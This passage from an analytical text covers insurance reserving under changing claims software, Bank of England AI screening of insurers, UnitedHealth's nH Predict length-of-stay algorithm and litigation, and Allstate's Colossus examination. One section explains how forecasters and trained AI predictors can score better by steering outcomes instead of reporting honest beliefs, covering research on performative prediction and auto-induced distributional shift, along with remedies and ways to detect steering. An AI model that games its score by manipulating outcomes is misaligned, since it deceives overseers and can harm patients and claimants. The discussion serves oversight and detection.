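In the examples so far, an insurer settled all its claims faster or all of them more slowly. *Evaluating Reserves in a Changing Claims Environment* (Halpert, Weinstein and Gonwa, 2001) describes insurers that were settling some claims faster and others more slowly. Their claims departments had split into specialist teams and installed "expert" software that estimated a reasonable settlement from details of the injury and a database of court verdicts.

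Large claims sped up because the software gave adjusters the confidence to make early offers on serious injuries that nobody disputed, such as a broken leg. Some small claims slowed down because it also gave adjusters a reason to leave them open, rather than raise the offer a little, when the injury was minor and hard to verify, such as neck pain after a slight collision.

Berquist and Sherman's adjustment for settlement speed assumes that large claims close last. Suppose an insurer has 80 claims of $10,000 and 20 of $100,000 each year, for a total of $2.8 million. It used to close 50 claims in the first year, all of them small, and pay $500,000. With the software it closes 60, including two large ones, and pays $780,000. The first 60 closures used to cost $600,000, so the standard adjustment multiplies $780,000 by 2.8/0.6, or 4.67. The resulting projection of $3.64 million is 30% too high,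 because closing two large claims early makes the year look more expensive than it is. Without any adjustment, the projection would be $4.37 million.

If software clears only the small claims, the adjustment can instead make the projection too low. It overestimates the cost of the additional closures and therefore restates old payments too high.

Halpert and colleagues propose a correction that sorts closed claims by size. In their example, an insurer had closed 1,255 claims from 1996 accidents by the end of 2000, and 161 of them had cost over $50,000. Based on older years, large claims should have made up 12.1% of closures at that stage, or about 151. They subtracted the ten extra claims from the payments at the average cost of $155,500 each, then did the same for other years and for smaller claims. The reserve for the seven most recent years fell by 4%, or by 10% without 2000, the newest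 year. Payments for 2000 were so low that the method multiplied them by 25, which turned a small upward correction into a large one.

The result depends on the 12.1%, which came from the latest year available. Using the average of the last three years, 11.0%, would have made the number of extra claims 23 instead of ten. Large claims had also become more common, which could explain the extra ones. Eight years after the accidents, 8.0% of closed claims from 1987 accidents had cost more than $50,000, compared with 11.9% from 1993 accidents. Nearly all the claims had closed by that age, so faster settlement can't account for the rise. Perhaps inflation had just pushed more claims over the fixed limit. Removing the extra claims from 1996 may therefore remove some that reflect a real increase in cost, and leave the insurer with too small a reserve.

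### A regression with eight observations

Claims departments also keep figures that never reach the triangle. Halpert and colleagues suggest using them to separate the insurer's own improvements from changes in the outside world. For a car insurer, they took the growth in payments between 12 and 24 months, already adjusted for settlement speed, and explained its yearly change with five others:

- the ratio of injury claims to property damage claims
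- the share of claimants with a lawyer
- the time taken to contact claimants
- medical inflation
- the use of seat belts.

The regression explained about 98% of the variation (an R-squared of 0.98). That is less impressive than it would be with a long history, because the regression used only eight yearly changes, from 1992 to 1999. Estimating five coefficients and a constant left just two degrees of freedom. Five columns of random numbers would on average "explain" 71% of the variation in eight observations, and would reach 98% about one time in 20. A fit this close would be even less surprising if an actuary had tried several sets of measures before settling on these five.

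The regression predicted that the growth factor would rise by 3.8% in 2000, although it had fallen in each of the three previous years. The 95% margin of error, calculated from the published residuals, is at least 3.3 percentage points before allowing for uncertainty in the coefficients, so the prediction is only weak evidence that the factor would rise at all. Using the prediction instead of the latest factors increased the reserve from $11.0 million to $11.3 million.

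Halpert and colleagues present the figures as a simplified illustration, advise checking that each coefficient has a plausible sign, and recommend frequent re-estimation. The measures are well chosen. If the share of claimants with lawyers drops soon after an insurer starts calling people within a day, the drop is useful evidence about the calls, and no payment table contains it. But eight national averages can't show how much of the improvement came from the calls, how much from seat belts and how much from medical prices. Regional or monthly data would provide more observations, and an insurer that introduced the calls in some regions first could compare them with the rest.

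### How the Bank of England screens insurers

A supervisor is further removed from an insurer's claims department than the insurer's own actuaries are. The Bank of England oversees more than 160 general insurers with about £160 billion of reserves, across roughly 775 combinations of firm and type of business. Its reviews used to take six months and covered only the largest firms. Claus and Wiltshire describe AI models that now scan claims triangles for the whole market, and the complete review takes four weeks. The models were trained on thousands of earlier datasets and score how closely new figures resemble known patterns of risk, and supervisors then investigate.

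The screening finds patterns faster and more consistently, but it uses the same triangles, so it adds no information about causes. The supervisors looked elsewhere for that information. Their account covers three suspicions about the figures for the end of 2024.

| Type of business | Pattern | Suspicion | Outside evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Payments rising relative to case reserves | Case reserves allow too little for inflation | Court and medical waiting times | Rejected |
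| Marine, aviation and transport | Payments rising relative to estimated final cost | Total reserves are weakening | Repair costs, steel prices, falling premiums, battery fires | Needs closer attention |
| Motor liability | Payments rising relative to incurred losses | Case reserves allow too little for inflation | Lower speed limits, safer cars, medical prices | Rejected |

In all three, the insurer had paid out more on recent years' claims by a given age, relative to what it had set aside or expected to pay. The verdicts differ mainly because of the outside evidence, some of which is rather indirect. For general liability, the supervisors attributed much of the change to faster settlement. They found that British court cases were reaching a hearing sooner and that Americans were waiting less for private medical appointments, but found no solid evidence of shorter medical waits in Ireland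 or Australia. A shorter wait for a doctor could well speed up an injury claim, but a count of closed claims would measure settlement speed directly.

Claus and Wiltshire were also reassured that insurers with weaker-looking case reserves often held more for claims not yet reported. This is a good reason to think that total reserves are adequate, which matters most to policyholders. But it is not evidence of faster settlement, because an insurer that knew its adjusters were reserving too little would also hold more for unreported claims to make up the difference.

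For motor insurance, the supervisors accepted that safer cars and quicker claims handling could explain the pattern. But they noted that case reserves were falling even faster than estimated final costs, and wanted this monitored. "Rejected" seems to mean that they had found a plausible innocent explanation, not that they had ruled out the other explanation.

### Eight firms out of eleven

The Bank's evidence that the approach works is a back-test. Supervisors opened discussions with 15 firms whose reserves seemed to be on an adverse trend at the end of 2023, and concluded that the trend was real at 11 of them. In 2024, eight of those 11 turned out to have reserved too little the year before.

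Eight out of 11 is 73%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 94%. Even a rate of 94% would be hard to interpret unless we knew how many of the other firms had reserved too little. Claus and Wiltshire give no results for those firms, nor for the four that the supervisors cleared. The table is based on the assumptions that there were 145 other firms and that none of the four cleared firms deteriorated.

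| Other firms that had reserved too little | Deteriorating firms that supervisors had approached |
|---|---|
| 7 of 145 (5%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| 29 of 145 (20%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| 77 of 145 (53%) | 8 of 85 (9%) |

In the first row, supervisors found more than half the problem firms by reviewing fewer than a tenth of the market. In the last row, choosing 15 firms at random would have done as well. A year in which claims inflation surprised everyone could produce results close to those in the last row. It would be fairest to compare the reviewed firms with others of similar size in the same types of business, since the supervisors concentrate on the cases that matter most.

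The result could also be partly self-fulfilling. A "deterioration" means an insurer raised its estimate of what old claims would cost. If the Bank of England has just asked an insurer whether its reserves are too low, the insurer may well raise them even if it thought they were adequate. The back-test would count the increase as a success for the screening.

Payments give some indication of which it was. Suppose an insurer held £100 million at the end of 2023 and expected to pay £30 million of it during 2024. If it paid £30 million and then raised its estimate of the rest from £70 million to £80 million, the £10 million deterioration comes entirely from its revised opinion. If it paid £40 million and still expected to pay another £70 million, the supervisor's questions are a less likely cause. This is not conclusive, because an insurer that starts settling claims faster will also pay more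 than expected in the first year and may be slow to lower its estimate of what remains. The most reliable test is the final cost of the claims once they close, which takes years for liability business.

Eight deteriorations out of 11 therefore cannot measure the screening's accuracy. This is not an argument against asking the questions, since a supervisor should prompt insurers to raise reserves that are too low.

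### AI triage, and AI for claimants

Current claims software divides claims much as the systems of 2001 did, but it uses more information. The triage software that the American Academy of Actuaries describes uses first reports, photographs and the claimant's own words to send simple claims to fast settlement, complex ones to adjusters and suspicious ones to investigators. The reinsurer Swiss Re handles more than 40,000 corporate claims a year and runs such a system on each one as soon as it receives notice, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*.

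The Academy warns that misclassified claims can delay payment or overload senior adjusters. An actuary may therefore see the mix of fast and slow claims change whenever the insurer updates the model or its thresholds, perhaps several times within one row of a triangle. The Academy gives no figures for the effect on settlement patterns, so the size of the distortion must still be inferred from older work on claims handling.

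Claimants also have AI. In Actuarial Review (2026), the actuarial consultant Samiksha Padiyar cites a survey in which 69% of legal professionals used AI in their daily work, up from 35% in 2025. Padiyar expects cheaper legal work to bring more lawsuits against insurers, longer settlement times and higher costs, and tells reserving actuaries to reassess their trends and case reserves. This is a reasoned forecast, not a measurement. If it is right, an insurer could settle simple claims faster and disputed ones more slowly. The overall settlement rate might then hardly change, so an actuary who checked only that rate would see no reason to adjust for either shift.

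American commercial motor insurance offers a current example of this difficulty. In *When the Past No Longer Predicts the Future*, Pipkorn, Kline and Brown (2026) combined the public accounts of 20 large insurers to measure "social inflation", the growth in claim costs from more lawsuits and larger awards. They found that the growth factors for paid losses were rising much faster than those for incurred losses. They say the reason is unclear, but suspect that insurers have begun to set fuller case reserves early on, which would leave incurred losses less room to grow.

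Slower settlement could also contribute. If insurers pay less in the first year, later payments will look larger by comparison, and the factors for paid losses will rise even if final costs do not. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study in which the share of motor liability claimants with lawyers rose from 69% to 92% between 2020 and 2024, and they note that claims with lawyers tend to stay open longer. Fuller reserves and slower payment can occur together, and closed-claim counts by age would help show how much each contributes.

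Their comparison of forecasting methods shows why an actuary must know what changed the latest figures before deciding how far to trust them. At the end of 2017, insurers expected losses from 2016 accidents to be 72% of premiums. The chain ladder, which follows recent data closely, gave 77%, and a method that held to its original assumptions gave 73%. By the end of 2024, the insurers' estimate had reached 79%. Trusting the recent data would have been right, because costs really had gone up. But the chain ladder responds just as readily to a change in how fast claims are paid, as in the payment software example.

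### What would settle the dispute

Records can distinguish between rival explanations if they cover the point on which the explanations differ. An insurer can often keep such records with little effort, for example by counting closed claims by size and by the route the software assigned, starting before the software is introduced. Actuarial Post's *The contribution of claims handling to reserving risk* recommends a timeline of events such as payment backlogs, new standard reserves and changes in the law, which otherwise only a few experts would remember. It also describes an index of the strength of case reserves. If the index shows at the start of a quarter that reserves are 5% weaker than normal, the actuary can allow for this at once. An insurer could build such an index by having adjusters, or the reserving model, value the same set of old claim files every quarter. Because the files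 stay the same, any change in their total value must come from the adjusters or the model.

These measures describe a change that has already begun. As Marais and Grove point out, no past data can test an actuary's view that new software will lengthen or shorten settlement. An insurer could measure the software's effect by sending a random half of suitable claims through it and handling the rest as before. If the first group has cost 50 after 12 months and the second 40, but both end up at 100, the software has changed only the timing. If the first group ends up at 95 instead, the software has also reduced the total cost, though perhaps because the insurer paid some claimants less than it owed them. For homeowners' claims, the insurer would know within about two years.

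The Bank of England mainly needs to record the model's ranking of every firm before contacting any of them, then follow them all. Supervisors could hardly leave a worrying insurer alone for the sake of an experiment, but they could compare firms just above and just below the score at which they start asking questions, and see whether reserves jump at that score while later payments do not. With 15 conversations a year, collecting enough cases would take many years.

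Insurers can eventually tell whether their reserves were adequate, because claims close and the total payments are then known. Hospitals have no equivalent check when a treated patient stays well, because the records can't show what would have happened without treatment. If a hospital never withholds alerts and has no sound estimate of the treatment's effect, ten more years of the same records will still be consistent with both a good model and a useless one.

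## Whether anyone gains when the prediction comes true

Most of the corrections described so far assume that nobody is trying to make the forecast come true. Clinicians who treat a patient after an alert are trying to help the patient, and any change in the model's measured accuracy is a side effect. With steering, someone gains when the outcome matches the forecast. An organisation can steer by rewarding staff for hitting the forecast. A predictor can steer if it scores better by issuing forecasts that make outcomes easier to predict.

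### A forecast with a staff target

nH Predict is an algorithm that estimates how many days a patient leaving hospital will need in a nursing home for rehabilitation. Its maker, naviHealth, manages such care for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

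In a series for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) reported from internal documents that naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm forecast. In 2023 the company tightened the target to less than 1%. The target applied to a manager's whole caseload, so ten patients with a combined forecast of 100 days were supposed to stay less than 101 days in total.

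The company confirmed that the target existed, but a spokesperson said it was one of several performance measures and that supervisors did not apply it to any individual patient's care. Former employees told STAT that they risked discipline or dismissal for missing the target, and one said she had lost her job partly for missing it and partly for late paperwork. UnitedHealth said naviHealth does not give staff incentives to use a tool to deny care.

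*Can Value-Based Rehabilitation in Skilled Nursing be Achieved with PDPM?* (Leibensberger, Terrell and Gaetano, 2019), an earlier naviHealth paper, shows how far stays can move towards a forecast. It describes the company's work for a health plan in the north-east between 2014 and 2019. Average stays fell from 18.7 days to 14.1, or from 29% above the algorithm's figure to 3% below it. These numbers imply that the forecast remained at about 14.5 days while stays shortened to roughly that length. The paper calls the algorithm's outputs "utilization targets" and says that the comparison records came from the top-performing nursing homes, judged partly by efficiency, so the figure was a goal as much as a forecast. The company also reported fewer readmissions to hospital and no loss of patients' physical function, but it had no comparison group.

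A target of this kind makes measured accuracy uninformative. Suppose five patients need 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26 days. One model reasonably forecasts 12, 12, 18, 24 and 24 days. Another forecasts 15 days for everyone, and a third forecasts five days for everyone. In the last column, the insurer stops paying on the forecast day and any patient still there goes home.

| Forecast | Average error if patients stay as long as they need | Average error if payment stops on the forecast day |
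|---|---|---|
| Reasonable model | 1.6 days | 0.8 days |
| 15 days for everyone | 5.4 days | 1.2 days |
| 5 days for everyone | 13 days | 0 |

When the insurer enforces the forecasts, the worst model has a perfect record, because the shortest forecast is the easiest to enforce. If the insurer then added the resulting stays to its database, later forecasts would be shorter too.

In practice, enforcement is less complete, because patients can appeal or pay for their own care. Ross and Herman describe Dolores Millam, who entered a Wisconsin nursing home in August 2020 with a broken leg and a forecast of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a couple of days after the forecast date. Millam stayed for nearly three months, and a judge later ruled that the insurer should pay for all of it. The forecast was about two days too short compared with the stay the insurer first agreed to cover, but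 more than two months too short compared with her actual stay.

A manager could also meet the caseload target with every individual forecast wrong, as long as the stays that were longer than forecast offset the shorter ones. The 2023 figure included patients who soon went back to hospital. If a patient with a ten-day forecast returned to hospital after three days, the manager's other patients could exceed their forecasts by a total of seven days without affecting the result.

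### What the courts have and have not decided

The plaintiffs in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023, allege that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to end coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and of good faith proceed. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

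UnitedHealth Group argues in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that only physicians deny coverage and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. Care coordinators, who may approve care but not deny it, do use the algorithm to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies.

No finding has yet settled whether nH Predict decides coverage. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, left that question for later. It required UnitedHealth to hand over records going back to November 2017 of how it evaluated and paid its coordinators, but not the algorithm's data or source code. The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth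 and nH Predict in 2019. That fits the plaintiffs' account, but UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's whole review process at the same time as the algorithm, so we can't tell which of them caused the rise.

In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to go ahead as a class action, and a trial could begin around December 2027.

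Many accounts of the case say that the algorithm has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces this number to the complaint, which bases it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with nothing known about the other 9,980. The selective-labels problem applies here too, since patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The true rate of wrongful denials could therefore be far below 90%, and it would still measure errors in the denials, not in the forecasts.

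### Why honest forecasts stop scoring best

The predictor itself can gain when its prediction comes true. Anyone who pays a forecaster, or trains an AI system to forecast, needs a scoring rule, which turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

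Squared error, treated as a penalty, is strictly proper. If the event's probability r is fixed, the forecast p affects only the second term of the earlier formula, r(1 − r) + (r − p)², so the best report is r. Another strictly proper rule is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers use the negative of this score as the loss when they train large language models to predict text.

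Both rules reward honesty only if the forecast cannot change r. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, and most work on scoring rules still makes it, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. When the forecast changes r, it also changes the first term, and a forecaster can reduce the penalty by making the outcome more certain. This is why extreme forecasts scored best in the earlier bank example.

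In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a report honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the report is out, which makes it self-consistent in the sense used earlier. They prove that for every strictly proper rule there are situations in which exactly one honest report exists and another report scores better. This can happen even when a change of one point in the forecast moves the outcome by less than one point. If the response to forecasts is smooth and drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring report is almost never honest, except possibly when it is a forecast of complete certainty.

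They also limit how dishonest it can be. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the probability that follows is at most

(strength of influence) × (distance of the forecast from 50%).

The ward that plans its beds reaches this limit exactly. Each point of forecast moved its event rate by half a point, and its best-scoring forecast was 42.5%, which is 7.5 points from 50%. The limit is therefore half of 7.5, or 3.75 points. The rate that followed was 38.75%, which is 3.75 points below the forecast.

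The next table applies squared error to a self-fulfilling forecast. In every row the honest forecast is 30%, and each percentage point the forecast rises above that raises the event rate by the amount in the first column.

| Rise in event rate per point of forecast | Best-scoring forecast | Event rate that follows | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 27.5% | 29.75% | 2.25 |
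| 0.3 | 15% | 25.5% | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 15% | 15 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 6% | 6 |

The last row should worry an overseer most. The forecast has lowered the event rate from 30% to 6%, yet it looks more accurate than those in the two rows above because it has largely fulfilled itself. Oesterheld and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where inaccuracy fell again once the influence exceeded about 0.5. A lower rate may be welcome if the event is a default, but the score would be the same if the event were a patient's recovery.

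Honesty would not remove the problem entirely, because there may be several honest forecasts. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper publishes the chance of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true if published. Their expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so 10% and 90% score equally well, and better than 60%, even though the bank would probably survive a forecast of 10% and probably fail after one of 90%.

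The researchers simulated 948 randomly generated worlds for questions with five possible answers. The best-scoring report differed from the forecaster's real belief by 0.10 on average, about the same as moving seven percentage points of probability from one answer to another. We can't learn from random worlds how much influence real forecasts have, but the errors are too large to dismiss as a technicality.

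### Training that selects for influence

A learning system can benefit from its influence without reasoning about it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when training will produce a learner that changes its own data. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks better by learning what readers like or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

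Their simplest experiment has two quantities to predict, both varying at random around zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. If both have a variance of 1, predicting zero every time gives a total average squared error of 2. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the error on the second, for a total of about 1.25.

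Ordinary training adjusts the learner to reduce its error on the current step. The penalty of 0.25 falls in that step and the benefit comes later, so the learner moves towards zero and behaves as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method that runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happened to predict more than 0.5 just before the comparison has a smaller error during it, so it is more likely to be copied. The researchers kept the same measure of performance, but with this new way of selecting learners they often obtained ones that steered.

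In a simulated news service, recommenders trained this way changed users' interests sooner, faster and further. The researchers tried to prevent this by moving each learner between separate copies of the environment, so that any benefit from its influence would go to another learner. This method worked in the simple experiments but not in the news service.

Neither these experiments nor Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations involved a language model. Training a model to predict existing text doesn't reward influence, because the model's predictions can't change that text. The risk arises when developers also train or select the model based on outcomes that came after people read its answers.

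Organisations can create the same selection pressure when they choose between models themselves. A hospital group might try a different model on each of ten wards, then adopt across the group whichever had the best observed accuracy. If one model leads staff to give up on patients with poor forecasts, its forecasts will come true more often, and the group may choose it for that reason, even if nobody intended this.

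### Removing the reward for steering

One remedy is to change the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no questions, a rule can make the best-scoring report as close to honest as desired if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But under their rule, the same mistake matters exponentially more near a probability of two-thirds than near one-half. A human forecaster might win millions in the first case and a few cents in the second, and an AI system might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. They show that every rule with this guarantee has a similar defect, and that no proper rule can give the guarantee for three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation of yes-or-no questions, in a model that also includes audits of the forecaster.

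It may be easier to stop the forecaster from getting credit for its influence. Repeated retraining does this, because each new forecast is fitted to outcomes that the previous one produced. Prediction markets come close when each trader is too small to move the price much. The counterfactual oracle described earlier also does this, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. With retraining, the forecast can still settle at a bad value, as the bank's did at 50%, but not because the score favours that value. The protection fails if the organisation retrains several models and then keeps whichever has the best record.

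Rubi Hudson, who worked with Oesterheld on the 2023 paper, has proposed making predictors compete. Suppose a clinician asks how likely a patient is to recover with a new treatment and with an old one, and the true probabilities are 60% and 5%. The clinician will choose the treatment with the better forecast, and only that forecast can be scored. If a single forecaster reports the true probabilities, the clinician chooses the new treatment and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.24. If it falsely claims that the new treatment never works, the clinician chooses the old one and the false forecast is never tested. The forecaster's expected error is then only about 0.05, because failure is nearly certain with the old treatment.

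Suppose there are two forecasters, and each one's score is the other's error minus its own. The patient's unpredictability adds the same amount to both errors, so it cancels out. If one forecaster says the new treatment never works, the other correctly says it works 60% of the time, and the clinician follows the more hopeful forecast, the first forecaster will score −0.36 on average. If both are honest, each scores zero and neither can gain by lying.

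This removes the motive to steer, but the forecasters can still be wrong. Two AI systems trained on the same records could make the same mistake and therefore agree. In the ECMO example, both might have learned from earlier deaths that such patients never survive. The clinician would see two forecasts of failure that look independent, and would be more likely to withhold the treatment than after seeing one.

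### What steering would look like in the records

An overseer can look for outcomes that cluster at the forecast. Reported therapy in American nursing homes clustered in this way, though at payment thresholds. Medicare used to pay more when a patient's weekly therapy reached set numbers of minutes. Leibensberger and colleagues quote a 2014 memo in which the US Medicare agency noted that the therapy reported was "just enough to surpass the relevant therapy minute threshold". We wouldn't expect patients' needs to cluster at a payment threshold, so the clustering is good evidence that the payments affected either the therapy or the reporting.

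Clustering at a forecast is harder to interpret, because an accurate forecast produces it too. The pattern of errors helps to distinguish accuracy from steering. In the example with five patients, the reasonable model was too low for two patients and too high for two when nobody enforced it. Under enforcement, no patient stayed longer than forecast. Steering would therefore be a likely explanation if many patients left on the forecast date and departures dropped sharply just after it. This pattern would not prove a motive. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews, and reviewing patients around the forecast date could by itself cause many stays to end then.

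A change in the target provides a better test. If stays moved closer to the forecasts when naviHealth tightened its target from 3% to 1%, and neither the algorithm nor the mix of patients had changed, the target would be the likely cause. The effect could be small, because the change reduces the permitted excess on a 17-day forecast by only about a third of a day. If stays typically vary by ten days around the forecast, an auditor would need roughly 13,600 patients before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting such a shift. NaviHealth's clients had about 15 million members in 2023, so finding enough patients would not be difficult.

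The strongest evidence would come from forecasts that nobody could act on. If a forecast is accurate when staff see it and inaccurate when they don't, its accuracy comes from its influence on them. An insurer could hide nH Predict's forecasts for a random group of patients, or run the algorithm on the files of patients who left nursing homes before July 2019, when naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealthcare. The second option would cost little, but it would be a fair test only if the developers hadn't trained the algorithm on those patients.

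The same comparison would show when a predictor is steering outcomes. Comparing its published forecasts with the outcomes is not enough, because in the table of self-fulfilling forecasts the gap between the two shrank to six points when the influence was strongest. If the forecast in that example were hidden, the event rate would not follow it.

However, a forecast that becomes more accurate when people see it is not always harmful. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict lets coordinators arrange home care and order safety equipment in time for a patient's discharge. If this preparation brings stays closer to the forecast, patients go home on the expected day with everything ready. If staff are instead ending payment to meet a target, patients go home before they are ready. The lengths of stay could be identical in both cases, so the overseer would have to find out what happened to the patients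 afterwards.

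## Finding side effects that the accuracy score leaves out

Overseers score a forecast of a nursing-home stay by comparing it with how long the patient stayed. If the patient goes home on the forecast day and breaks a hip there a week later, the forecast still counts as correct. An overseer could solve every measurement problem described so far and know the model's exact accuracy without learning about the broken hip.

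Some side effects harm the people the model scores, such as an injured driver who receives less than the claim is worth. Others harm third parties. For example, the car insurer saves money when the driver's health insurer pays for treatment that the car insurer should have covered.

A burden can also move to another time or budget within the same organisation. Halpert and colleagues describe insurers that gave more lawsuits to salaried lawyers instead of outside firms. Outside firms bill for their cases, but the insurer has to decide how to divide a salary between claims, so legal costs per claim can appear to fall when total spending has not. Claims triage can also move a burden if it speeds up simple claims but overloads the senior adjusters who handle the difficult ones.

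### Less fraud or underpaid claimants

Halpert and colleagues expected insurers with "smart" claims systems to make lower average payments, leave more minor claims open, close more claims without payment and spend more on handling claims. They attributed these changes to consistent valuations, firmer negotiation and better fraud detection. An insurer that underpaid honest claimants could produce the same changes.

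Suppose an insurer pays $5,000 to each of the 1,000 people who claim for minor injuries every year. After the insurer installs new software, its total payments fall by $1 million. The table lists three possible reasons.

| | Before | Fraudulent claims refused | Everyone paid 20% less | Genuine claims refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims closed without payment | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Average payment on paid claims | $5,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
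| Total paid | $5 million | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Loss to genuine claimants | | None | $1 million | $1 million |

The insurer's payment records contain the first three rows. Those rows show whether the insurer paid everyone less or refused some claims outright, but they would be the same whether the 200 refused claims were fraudulent or genuine. Counting the claims that software flags doesn't settle this either. According to PYMNTS, Swiss Re's claims system raised more than 1,000 alerts for possible irregularities in its first year, but that count doesn't show how many of the alerts were for actual fraud.

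What claimants do next provides more evidence, although every measure has a weakness.

| Measure | If the insurer is stopping fraud | If it is underpaying | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reopened and paid more | Little change | Rise | People who settle an injury claim usually give up the right to ask for more |
| Complaints that regulators uphold | Little change | Rise | Few people complain |
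| Claimants with lawyers | Little change or a fall | Rise | A quick settlement may come before the claimant thinks of hiring one |
| Refusals overturned on appeal or in court | Little change | Rise | People with strong cases are more likely to appeal |
| Claims closed without payment | Rise | Rise if it refuses genuine claims | Fits both explanations |
| Handling cost per claim | Rise | Rise if claimants resist | Fits both explanations |

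Lawyer involvement is particularly hard to interpret. Halpert and colleagues report that claims departments commonly try to contact claimants within a day or two, partly to settle simple claims quickly and avoid lawsuits. Early contact may be good service, but it may also lead people to settle before they know how badly they are hurt.

Handling costs affect whether the software is worth having, although they can't be used to tell the explanations apart. If the insurer in the example spends an extra $400 investigating each of its 1,000 claims, it loses $400,000 of the $1 million it saved.

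A random sample of refused claims would be better evidence than any of these measures, because it doesn't depend on who complains. Suppose an insurer has refused 10,000 claims, and independent reviewers examine 50 of them without seeing the software's valuation. If they judge 10 to be genuine, the estimated rate of wrongful refusal is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 34%. Even at 10%, the insurer would have refused 1,000 genuine claims. The review would miss anyone who never claimed, and Halpert and colleagues thought a tough policy on minor injuries might eventually discourage such claims altogether.

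### What regulators found at Allstate

Allstate, a large American car insurer, redesigned its claims process in the mid-1990s because its injury payments were rising faster than inflation and its competitors' payments. At about the same time, it adopted Colossus, a program that helps adjusters value injuries. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010), which includes the agreement that ended a multi-state examination, describes how Colossus works. An adjuster enters details of the injury, treatment and prognosis. About 10,000 rules convert these into severity points, and a curve converts the points into a dollar range for general damages, which compensate for harms such as pain rather than for bills. Allstate updated the curve every 12 to 18 months, using recent settlements in each of 119 regions.

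Regulators from Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York led the examination, which began in March 2009. A New York official told NU Online News Service (2010) that the program had been a "black box to regulators". Over more than 8,500 hours, the examiners reviewed over a million pages, interviewed more than 40 current and former claims employees, and obtained data on nearly two million injury claims.

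The examiners found no "institutional issues involving underpayment of claims" and no rule that made adjusters settle within the range that Colossus recommended. But they found that managers needed to supervise the program more closely, especially the choice of past settlements used to update it. Leaving out high settlements would lower later recommendations. ProgramBusiness' *Allstate Agrees to Pay $10M to States in Claims Handling Settlement* reports that examiners saw "too much subjectivity" in that choice, though the order records no evidence of impropriety in any particular selection.

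This is good evidence that Allstate had no formal policy of underpaying, but much weaker evidence that claimants received what they were owed. The lead regulators decided that a planned third phase, in which examiners would have read individual claim files, was unnecessary. The order therefore contains no finding about the payment of any particular claim. Comparing payments with earlier ones could not have isolated the effect of Colossus either, because Allstate introduced the program and the wider redesign together.

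Over 90% of claims valued with Colossus settled within a range that Allstate's evaluation consultants had set. That would happen if the ranges were fair or if most claimants accepted whatever Allstate offered.

The settlement's target for updating Colossus has the same limitation. Allstate agreed to aim for a payment rate as close to 1.00 as possible, where the rate is the total paid divided by the total Colossus recommended. It would generally adjust the curve if the rate was below 0.98 or above 1.02. Suppose an independent reviewer would value each of a region's 100 claims at $10,000, but Colossus recommends $8,000 for each. Ninety claimants accept the recommended amount, and ten hold out for $10,000.

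| | Recommendation | Total paid | Payment rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review | $8,000 | $820,000 | 1.025 | Raise the curve |
| Second review | $8,200 | $838,000 | 1.022 | Raise the curve |
| Third review | $8,380 | $854,200 | 1.019 | Leave the curve alone |

By the third review, the program looks accurate to within 2%, but 90 of the 100 claimants are still receiving 16% less than their claims are worth. The calculation also leaves out every claim that Allstate closed without payment, and every claim where it paid no more than the bills and lost wages entered into Colossus. Excluding these claims may be sensible when updating a curve for general damages, but it removes many of the people most likely to have been underpaid. As one safeguard, Allstate must review how a region evaluates claims if the region's curve has stayed the same at two updates in a row.

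The agreement required several other changes:

- Allstate had to tell claimants that it might use Colossus.
- It could not require adjusters to settle on the basis of the Colossus value alone, or reward them for settling above or below it.
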